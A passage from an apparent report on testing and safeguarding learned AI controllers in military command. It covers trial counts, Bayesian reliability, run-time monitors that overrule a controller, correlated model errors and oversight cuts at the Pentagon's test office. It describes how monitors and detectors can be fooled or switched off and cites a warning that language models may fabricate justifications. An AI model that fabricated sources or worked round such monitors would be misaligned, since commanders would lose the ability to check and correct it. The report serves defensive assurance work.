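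The limit to what testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much confidence the buyer wants. Some readers took Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper to mean that there is one fixed limit, but Littlewood and Strigini reject that reading. For a learned controller in command, u and the graders will often set the limit, because computing time is cheap.

### Tests that go out of date

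The test rule works only if future decisions resemble the trials, and an enemy has reason to make them differ. A flaw that appears in one situation in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance of going undetected in 2,995 random trials, but an enemy who discovers it can create that situation on purpose.

Updating a controller also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program, so testers can regain confidence only by running the repaired version for a long time. If a supplier updated its language model every month, retesting each version to support even the 1 percent claim would take about 450 officer-hours of grading a month, or the work of nearly three full-time officers.

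An army can reduce this work by freezing the version it has tested, but it would then go without improvements. It could also repeat the old vignettes and have officers grade only the answers that changed. If 280 of 299 answers stayed the same, only 19 would need grading. Reusing the vignettes works only if the developers have never seen them, because otherwise the new version may have learned the answers.

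### Adding what the army already knows

The 95 percent confidence in the 299-trial rule means that a controller with a 1 percent error rate would pass no more than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that a controller that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good. That chance also depends on how many of the candidates were good to begin with, and the rule uses only the test results. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates err once in 1,000 decisions and the other 90 err once in 100. About seven of the good ones and four or five of the bad ones would pass, so more than a third of the controllers that passed would be bad.

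Bayesian inference takes the starting proportions into account. The assessor begins with a prior, a probability based on other evidence, and updates it with the test results. If θ is the prior probability that the controller is good, g is the error rate of a good controller and b that of a bad one, then after n clean trials

P(good) = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With g at 0.1 percent and b at 1 percent, the results are:

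| Prior chance that the controller is good | After 100 clean trials | Clean trials needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 479 |
| 50% | 71% | 326 |
| 80% | 91% | 173 |
| 90% | 96% | 83 |

An army that starts 80 percent sure that its river-crossing controller is reliable enough needs 173 trials without an error to become 95 percent sure. At that point, the chance of at least one error in the next five decisive choices is about 0.7 percent. If the controller instead got one of its first 100 trials wrong, the army's confidence would fall from 80 percent to about 50 percent.

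A real controller's error rate could take many values, and few assessors could defend a complete prior over them. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as the assessor being 80 percent sure that the error rate is 0.1 percent or lower. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the method then finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with that statement would give. When testing finds no errors and the target is 1 percent, the prior that gives the lowest confidence puts 80 percent of the probability at exactly 0.1 percent and the rest just above 1 percent. The table therefore already gives the conservative answers.

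Other work extends the method to problems that armies would face. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with trials that may not be independent, such as several vignettes set on the same river. Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives worst-case values for the probability that software will run without failure in future. That probability is closer to what a commander wants to know than a bound on p.

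The answer then depends on whether the army can justify its 80 percent. If all of a developer's last n products met the requirement and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successful controllers out of three would therefore give 80 percent. But this figure applies only if someone has established that those three controllers met the requirement and if the new one is very similar to them. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, and retraining makes the comparison harder.

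In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require a number, and a project that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Looking for failures on purpose

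Most random trials test situations the controller handles well. If floods occur in one simulated battle in 50, a tester who wants to see 300 floods has to run about 15,000 random battles. Setting the simulator to produce a flood every time reduces that to 300. If the controller chooses the wrong site in 30 of those 300, its error rate in floods is 10 percent, and floods contribute 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 percentage points, to its overall error rate.

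The calculation requires knowing how often floods really happen. Weather records can supply that figure, but no comparable records exist for how often an enemy would place decoys by the southern ford.

The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), lists several ways to search for faults. Fuzz testing feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. Differential testing gives the same problem to similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. Combinatorial testing looks for faults caused by interactions between inputs. With five kinds of disturbance at five levels each, testing every combination would take 3,125 runs, but 25 well-chosen runs can include every pair of levels from any two disturbances. A test that covered every pairing of sensor and weather would have included the infrared weapon assigned to a target under cloud.

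A search for flaws that finds none doesn't show that the failure rate is below 3/n, because its trials were not a fair sample of real use. It shows only that these testers found no flaw with these methods. Choosing where to look still takes expert judgement. In their drone study, Senczyszyn and colleagues list actively selecting disturbances as future work. An army has to divide its budget between tests that find flaws and tests that estimate how often the remaining flaws will matter, because it needs both.

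### Predicting rare failures from common ones

Testers might also estimate the rate of a failure they have rarely seen by measuring how close the controller comes to it. In the river crossing, they could record how many minutes the reserve has to spare when it reaches the bridgehead. Suppose the reserve has less than 60 minutes to spare in 10 percent of simulated battles and less than 30 in 1 percent. If the pattern continues, it will arrive too late in 0.1 percent. In 1,000 battles, testers would expect to see only one late arrival, but they could base their estimate on 100 battles with less than 60 minutes to spare, including ten with less than 30.

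The forecast holds only if the pattern continues. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this kind of assumption is unsafe for software, because software fails on specific combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gradually becomes too great. A controller that misreads one map symbol could send the reserve to the wrong bridge while the rest of the battle was going well, and the earlier margins would not have predicted the mistake.

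Data that Butler and Finelli took from an older experiment show how unstable extrapolation can be. As programmers removed bugs from one program, its failure rate per input fell as follows:

| Bugs removed | Failure rate per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 4 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 6 | 0.077% |

A line fitted to the logarithms of all six rates gives 0.006 percent for the next bug. But most of the fall came early, and continuing the trend of the last four rows gives about 0.05 percent, roughly eight times as much. The two forecasts differ this much after only one step, and reaching Butler and Finelli's requirement of one failure in a billion missions would take many more steps. Even if the fitted line were right, finding the last bug necessary to meet that requirement would take 340,000 years of testing.

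For a command controller, the target is much closer to what testers can observe, so extrapolation has a better chance of working. It is most useful as a warning. If the reserve's margin shrinks from one version to the next, the developers should find out why, even if nobody trusts the forecast of 0.1 percent.

### Measuring AI agents by more than accuracy

Some aspects of reliability show up in far fewer trials than a rare failure does. Rabanser and colleagues, who found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, used 12 measures in four groups:

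| Group | What they did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Agents chose similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail | Most models coped with failed tools and new formats, but many did worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was in its finished work | Stated confidence came closer to actual success rates, but often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones |
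| Safety | Had a language model check for broken rules | The newest models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

The robustness result should worry commanders, because two officers rarely describe a situation in the same words. A tester can easily check whether wording changes the plan by having five officers write the same request in their own words and comparing the resulting plans.

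The predictability result covers calibration and discrimination separately. Discrimination is the chance that, given one right and one wrong answer, the agent was more confident in the right one. A controller that marks every output 95 percent is perfectly calibrated if 95 percent of its outputs are right, but its confidence can't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. An officer with time to check only three of 20 recommendations needs discrimination to choose which three. In these tests, discrimination generally improved on customer service tasks, but on general assistant tasks it did not clearly improve, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

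Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and does not always use the same one.

The study also shows how hard grading is. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service benchmark, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents scored higher for accuracy on those, and their confidence estimates looked better too, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct answer look overconfident. Nearly half the tasks in a published test about airline bookings were faulty, so an army should expect mistakes in its own answer keys for battle plans.

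These tests are too small to support a claim about rare failures. An agent that broke no rule in any of the 26 tasks could still break one in up to 11 percent of new tasks, and running the same 26 tasks five times adds little evidence about new ones. The measures are better suited to comparing products and finding weak points. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves its trial stage, and higher minimums for agents that act without human approval.

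### What the Pentagon asks its testers to do

Operational tests take place under realistic conditions with the people who will use the system. For AI, DoD Manual 5000.101 requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see and that includes situations unlike those in training. Testers must also test the model as part of the whole system, including the people who work with it, and assess whether users can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. Testing continues after the system enters service so that testers can detect changes in the incoming data and evaluate updates to the model.

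The manual doesn't set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate. The test agencies have to define what makes a test adequate, and could use the 3/n rule.

But the manual, as issued in December 2024, "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types". The Pentagon said it would update the manual once test procedures for those applications matured. The manual covers an image recogniser trained on labelled pictures, but not a reinforcement learning commander or a planner built on a language model. A testing agency can still use the manual's methods for these systems. Independent test data, for example, would be just as useful for a planning tool.

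The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February, covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. The department completed a companion for autonomous systems in September (Department of Defense, 2025). The think tank CNAS (2025) advises testers to keep revising their measures, because a model's technical scores may not reflect how well it performs in operations.

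The manual also tells testers to base the scope of a test on a mission-based risk assessment. Brunton and Saunders describe a version derived from STPA in which analysts also trace the ways an enemy could bring about each dangerous state or action, try out the resulting scenarios in wargames or simulations, and rank them for live testing. An army that can run only 100 graded trials could use such a ranking to concentrate them on the choices about the reserve and the crossing site. Those trials would no longer be a random sample of the controller's work, but they could support a separate bound for each decisive choice if testers fairly varied the situations in which the controller made that choice.

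### The operational test office after the 2025 cuts

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that issued the manual, oversees the services' tests and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, saying it did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Former senior defense officials told the magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight.

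The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. A letter from two Democratic lawmakers, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), quotes these figures from the audit:

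| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Programmes under the office's oversight | 265 | 173 |

The staff cuts may not explain the whole fall in the second row, since GAO cites several factors behind the shorter list. The office also lost its contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the Pentagon's central store of raw test data, and for about two months the office's staff could not access that store. An assessor needs this kind of data to base a prior on the record of earlier systems.

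Oversight is thinnest for programmes on the Pentagon's fast track for new equipment. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that work. GAO also raised the concern that the services might be using this route and other rapid prototyping to avoid operational testing. Some command software, such as the theatre planning tool Thunderforge, arrives through prototype contracts, so Congress's decision on whether to require oversight outside the major programmes could directly affect learned controllers.

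The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Outsiders have also lost a source of evidence. By 31 July 2026 the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, and the two lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore them (Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Those reports described how major weapons had performed in tests. Without them, a researcher or an allied army is less likely to learn how many trials a system passed, under what conditions, and which version was tested.

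## Designing command systems that survive a controller's failure

A controller that passes 299 trials without an error may still be wrong in one decision in a hundred, so a command system has to be designed so that the mission can still succeed when the controller fails. A designer can stop wrong outputs from leaving the machine (lower p), make them easier for the staff to catch (higher d), or arrange the operation so that an uncaught error is less likely to make the mission fail (lower c).

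### Run-time assurance in aircraft

In run-time assurance, a simple monitor can overrule a controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

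Engineers call the classic design simplex. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, it pairs a high-performance controller that comes with no guarantee of safety with a simple backup controller, and a monitor decides which of them is in charge. In outline:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the aircraft, and whether the backup could still recover from there.
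3. If the backup could recover, a switch lets the action through. If not, the switch gives control to the backup.

The monitor has to look ahead because a system can be within its limits and already past saving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. A car at distance D from the wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, can stop only if

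v² ≤ 2aD

so the monitor has to apply the brakes while this is still true.

The monitor doesn't need information about how the learned controller works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority: the learned controller proposes actions but may carry them out only while the monitor allows it. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to reverify the monitor each time the controller changes. That could save an army a lot of retesting, but only for the limits the monitor enforces.

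Later designs relax some of the original requirements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that checks the backup's actions during use, so nobody has to prove beforehand that the backup is always safe. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) presents a design that lets the learned controller take over again and retrains it during use to make it safer.

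Lockheed Martin, one of the developers of Auto GCAS, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014 (*Auto GCAS*). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because the two pages date from different times. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

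Those rescues all involved human pilots. So did the flights in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which tested a newer monitor that gradually blends a recovery manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the monitor kept a modified F-16 within its limits on altitude, g-force and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a monitor over a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the same aircraft.

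The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements with "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" last. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and pulled out when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to require that the system take over only in the last 1.5 seconds before a recovery would come too late.

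### What a monitor can check in a plan

Singletary and colleagues list three things their monitor needs. A river crossing supplies only part of each.

| What the monitor needs | In an F-16 | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| A model of how the system moves | Equations of flight | March times and bridge loads, but no equation for the enemy's response |
| A number that shows whether a state is safe | Height above the minimum altitude | Fuel left or water depth, but nothing comparable for whether the ridge will hold |
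| A backup manoeuvre | Return to level flight | Halting, which may be the worst choice for a brigade that is half across |

The hardest problem is the lack of a safe backup. An aircraft can usually fly level safely while someone decides what to do, but a halted brigade is vulnerable to attack. A monitor for plans can therefore do little more than reject a plan and send it back to the staff, who need time to find another.

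No formula can show which plan is safe, but a monitor can still check whether a plan is possible and permitted.

| Check | Example of a rule | How a bad plan could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Every vehicle reaches its next supply point with a fifth of its fuel left | The fuel reports are a day old |
| Timing | No unit starts before the unit it depends on has finished | The march times assume dry roads |
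| Range | Every weapon can reach its target from where the launcher will be | The launcher is stuck in traffic |
| Weather against sensor | No infrared weapon goes to a target under cloud | The forecast is wrong |
| Friendly units | No two columns use one road at once, and no shell lands near friendly troops | A patrol is missing from the map |
| Rules of engagement | No strike hits a protected site, such as the dam | The list of protected sites is incomplete |

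The weather rule would catch the subtle mistake from the DASH-2 experiment, and a simple map overlay could have rejected the strike planner's routes through closed airspace. The monitor can also enforce requirements from a hazard analysis, such as that the latest report on the state of the bridge be no more than five minutes old.

A monitor can approve an unsafe plan if its information is wrong. Suppose a rule bars vehicles from water deeper than 1.2 metres. A monitor that reads the river gauge directly will reject a plan to cross the flooded ford, but one that reads the staff's shared map, which shows the ford as open, will approve it. A designer should therefore give the monitor its own source of data for the few facts that matter most, even if that requires a second gauge or a soldier to measure the depth with a pole.

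False alarms also add up across checks. If each of the six checks wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound outputs, and their errors are independent, together they reject about 6 percent. An operation with 1,000 outputs would then have roughly 60 false alarms, and a tired staff may turn the monitor off, as the pilot predicted.

A plan can also pass every check a monitor makes and still lose the battle. If the enemy's attack is a feint, an order to commit the reserve may be wrong even if the reserve has enough fuel, a clear road and a sound bridge. A monitor can lower p for the start time, the crossing site and the first strike, but it lowers p much less for the decision to commit the reserve, which carried the most risk.

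### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A controller could also decline to answer when a situation differs too much from its training. Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, proposes that a decision aid should recognise when it is uncertain or likely to fail, alert its operators and revert to manual operation. Designers have several ways to detect an unfamiliar situation:

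- They can compare each input with the range of values in training. This catches a river gauge that reads higher than ever before, but misses a new combination of ordinary values.
- They can measure how far the whole situation lies from the nearest training examples. Two battles can look alike on the map, though, while the enemy has different intentions.
- They can train several controllers separately and treat disagreement as a warning. This fails when all of them have the same gap in their training.
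- They can put the same question to a language model several times in different words. Companies rarely publish their training text, so this may be the only one of these methods open to an army that buys its model.

Any such detector will miss some unfamiliar situations and flag some familiar ones. Suppose it flags 80 percent of unfamiliar situations and 5 percent of familiar ones. The table pairs this detector with the hypothetical controller that errs in 1 percent of familiar situations and 40 percent of unfamiliar ones.

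| | Routine outputs | Decisive choices |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situations | 2% | 30% |
| Situations flagged | 6.5% | 27.5% |
| Flags that are false alarms | 75% | 13% |
| Controller's errors without the detector | 1.8% | 12.7% |
| Controller's errors if it declines when flagged | 1.1% | 3.1% |

Three out of four of the detector's flags on routine work are false, so the staff will soon learn to ignore them. Most flags on decisive choices are genuine, so an army could use the detector only for those choices, or make it more sensitive for them.

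The staff then has to make the 27.5 percent of decisive choices that the controller declines. Handing over these choices reduces total errors only if the staff gets fewer than about 35 percent of them wrong. The staff may not do that well, because a situation unfamiliar to the controller may also be unfamiliar to the staff, as the DASH-3 problems were to the human planners.

An experiment on a related task shows how false alarms trade off against misses. Johnson reports results from a 2021 thesis by Daniel Edwards, in which models predicted whether a ship with a laser weapon would lose to a swarm of drones. On 35 simulated battles in which the ship shot at the closest drone first, one model raised eight false alarms and missed no losses. A second raised five and missed one, and a third raised three and missed two. The third was right most often, but it also missed the most losses, and missing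 a loss is a more serious mistake than raising a false alarm. With so few battles, these differences could be due to chance.

An enemy can exploit both kinds of mistake. It can stage harmless but unusual events until the staff ignores the detector's warnings, or it can make a trap look ordinary. A detector can still lower p when the controller declines to answer, or raise d when reviewers use its flags to decide which outputs to check first.

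### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Two controllers that are each wrong 3 percent of the time, and fail independently, are both wrong 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09 percent of the time. But they may also have common-cause failures, which happen together because the controllers share a weakness. If a share β of each controller's failures has a common cause, then

P(both wrong) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 10 percent, this gives 0.30 + 0.07, or about 0.37 percent, four times the figure for independent failures. The 0.30 comes from the common cause.

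When a second controller disagrees with the first, which happens in about 6 percent of cases if the two are independent, somebody still has to work out which is right. The second controller therefore mainly raises d, by showing the staff which outputs to examine. Two written plans will always differ in some details, so the comparison has to be between specific choices, such as the northern site or the southern ford.

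The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently used ordinary software. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about a tenth as many shared failures.

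The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. Several supporters of the technique criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper concluded that redundancy may give less reliability than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

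*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs shared mistakes even when they were written by different companies' agents or in different programming languages. For example, many computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

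Majority voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures to 131, from 387 for a single program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting protects a buyer who has unknowingly picked a very bad program, but it can't remove an error that most of the group shares.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option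 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent.

High confidence does not rule out a shared mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a small exploratory test in which models from two companies were highly confident in the same wrong answers to science questions. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no vote can succeed on a question that every model gets wrong. In Chen's test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent.

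Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that turns such measurements into a joint error rate. For two controllers with the same error rate p and a correlation ρ between their errors,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to two controllers that are each wrong 3 percent of the time and choose between two sites. The last column shows how many of one controller's errors a disagreement would expose.

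| Overlap between errors | Both wrong | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 0.09% | 97% |
| 10% have a common cause | 0.37% | 88% |
| ρ = 0.25, as Gorbett and colleagues measured for model outputs | 0.82% | 73% |
| ρ = 0.39, as Kohli measured for a panel of nine models | 1.2% | 59% |
| Complete | 3% | 0% |

The two measured correlations come from models that judged short statements and made far more errors than 3 percent, so applying them to a planner is a guess. Proving that a pair matches the first row would also take about 3,300 trials without a joint error. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that such proof would be impossible for the most demanding systems.

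The ρ of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth:

votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models would not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. An officer who sees nine controllers recommend the same crossing site should therefore count this as about two independent recommendations.

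Buying the second controller from another company may not help much. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another, that rate rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered more, so accuracy should be the main criterion for choosing the second controller.

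Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If a staff asks a planner separately whether the ford is passable and whether it is impassable, and the planner answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. In their tests, checks of this kind exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that two models shared. Such checks can't detect wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

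A second opinion from a human may be more independent than one from another model. In Kohli's tests, human annotators' errors overlapped less than the models' errors did. A few officers could choose a crossing site using their own map and reconnaissance reports before they see the controller's answer, since seeing it first would make automation bias more likely.

### Tracing each claim to its source

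A reviewer can check a plan much faster if each claim links to its evidence. For "the southern ford is passable", the link should open the gauge reading or the scout's report, with the time of the observation and a label showing whether a person or a program drew the conclusion.

Suppose a plan rests on 20 claims, one of which is false, and an officer has 20 minutes to check them. If finding each source takes four minutes, the officer can check five claims and has a 25 percent chance of checking the false one. If links to the sources cut this to one minute, the officer can check all 20. If the officer recognises 70 percent of errors on seeing the evidence and gets 80 percent of the corrections through in time, the links raise d, the chance that the error is corrected in time, from 0.14 to 0.56.

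In the case of the Chinese ship, the first reader would have learned from a label what officials learned only just before the boarding. At Minab, a date next to the target might have shown how old the imagery was, although nobody can know whether a planner with hundreds of targets to process would have acted on it.

The software that retrieves a document should create the link between a claim and that document, because a language model can generate false sources as well as false facts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such models may fabricate justifications. Even a genuine link can point to a document that doesn't support the claim. Three reports may also repeat the same mistaken observation. Software could trace each report back to the original observation and show the officer that all three rely on it.

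A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no documents to cite, but the staff can find out which inputs affect its recommendation by changing them one at a time and running it again. If marking a ford as closed changes the recommendation, the state of the ford is worth checking. Testing a planner's 20 facts this way would take 20 extra runs, which a fast tool can finish in minutes, but testing every pair of facts would take much longer.

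### Keeping the operation recoverable

The measures described so far help prevent or catch errors. A commander can also make uncaught errors less damaging (a lower c), whatever their cause.

One way is to delay the step that is hard to reverse. The commander could hold the bridging equipment at a road junction between the two crossing sites until scouts have reached both banks. If this lowers c for the crossing site from 0.8 to 0.4, the risk from that choice falls from 0.96 to 0.48 percent.

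But waiting at the junction delays the brigade on every operation, even when the controller was right from the start. If the wait adds more than about half a percentage point to the risk of failure, for example because the bridge opens after daybreak, the brigade is better off going straight to the recommended site. Sending the reserve across in two halves involves the same tradeoff. It limits the damage if the attack is a feint, but a real attack may overwhelm the first half before the second arrives.

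A fallback plan lowers c only if the staff prepares it in advance and states when to use it. For example, the brigade might switch to the second site if no vehicle has crossed by 3:00. The staff must also keep checking that the fallback is still possible, much as Mehmood and colleagues check their backup controller during use. After a week of rain, the southern ford may be too deep to cross. The fallback shouldn't depend on the same map or network as the main plan, so printed maps and a radio schedule are sensible precautions.

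The staff must also be able to plan without the controller. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that officers develop judgement by exercising it, and that relying on AI deprives them of this practice. They also worry that forces using the same AI models will lose the variety of thinking that helps people notice deception. They recommend non-digital fallbacks and training that makes officers challenge AI recommendations. An army could test whether its staff can plan without the controller by switching it off in some exercises and measuring how long planning takes and how good the plans are. Manual planning is not an adequate fallback if it takes longer than the crisis allows, for example 12 hours in a crisis that lasts six.

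Commanders can limit what the controller may decide. CSET advises them to set the time, place and context in which their units may use decision-support systems, and to have the units certified regularly. It also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models don't exist. On that basis, the controller could set fuel loads on its own, recommend a crossing site, and only supply facts for the decision about the reserve.

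*AI and Autonomy in War*, a summary by the American research organisation CNA, describes the decision to use force as a process that runs from the commander's intent and rules of engagement to the final targeting decision. A commander can set a limit at any point in this process. But banning the controller from making the decision about the reserve is safer only if the staff, working alone, is wrong less than 2.4 percent of the time, which is how often bad advice gets past review.

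### Combining the measures at the river

The next table starts from the earlier estimate of a 5.1 percent chance that the controller's errors cause mission failure, then adds one measure at a time. The effect of each measure is invented.

| Measure added | What changes | Chance of losing the mission |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.1% |
| Monitor | p halves for the start, the site and the first strike, but d falls by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 there | 4.3% |
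| Reversible steps | c falls from 0.8 to 0.4 for the site and from 0.9 to 0.5 for the reserve | 3.0% |
| Links to sources | d rises from 0.2 to 0.4 for the reserve | 2.7% |

The monitor has a modest effect because it stops many errors that reviewers were already catching and does not improve the reserve here. If d had stayed the same, the risk would have fallen to 4.0 percent. Reversible steps reduce the risk most in this example, although the table does not include the time they take.

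Adding the measures like this also assumes they don't all fail at once. If the monitor, a second controller and the linked sources all rely on the same wrong map, they will all show the flooded ford as passable. The brigade then depends on a scout who measures the water, or on bridging equipment that is still at the junction.

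## Is the risk worth taking?

In the river-crossing example, the chance that the controller's errors cause the mission to fail is 5.1 percent without the safeguards and 2.7 percent with them. Whether a commander should accept the remaining risk depends on the controller's benefits and how well the staff would do without it.

### The case against, in five premises

The argument against relying on learned controllers for decisive choices runs as follows:

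1. Learned controllers fail in ways that nobody finds before they enter service.
2. Some of these failures affect decisive choices.
3. Human review will not reliably catch them in time.
4. The resulting loss can't be undone.
5. No gain from using a controller for these choices is large enough to make up for that loss.

Therefore, commanders should not rely on learned controllers for decisive choices.

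The first four premises imply only that there is a risk. The fifth compares that risk with a benefit, so someone can accept the first four and still reject the conclusion.

Few people would deny premise 1, but an army can know that failures are rare without finding every flaw. If a controller got through 299 fair trials without a failure, that would be good evidence that its error rate is below 1 percent. But the trials are no longer a fair guide once an enemy has had time to study the controller, and that is when the premise is most worrying.

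An army might try to avoid premise 2 by limiting the controller to routine work. It can do that when everyone knows beforehand that a choice is decisive, as with committing the reserve, but some choices are recognized as decisive only afterwards. The school at Minab was one target among many on the first day of the war with Iran, and the planners evidently didn't think it needed special care.

The best objection to premise 3 is that people check most carefully when the stakes are highest. For example, officials rechecked the intelligence before boarding the Chinese ship. But rechecking takes time and requires evidence that doesn't come from the controller. The staff has both when it chooses the crossing site three days ahead, but may have neither when it commits the reserve at dawn. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger for committing the reserve than for choosing the site.

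Premise 4 also applies to human decisions, including the decision to wait. If the commander holds the reserve back while the staff argues, the bridgehead may fall, and nobody can undo that either. Irreversibility makes it more important to avoid errors, but it doesn't show that the staff is less likely to make one than the controller is. It does count against controllers in one respect, because copies of the same program can make the same irreversible mistake in ten brigades at once.

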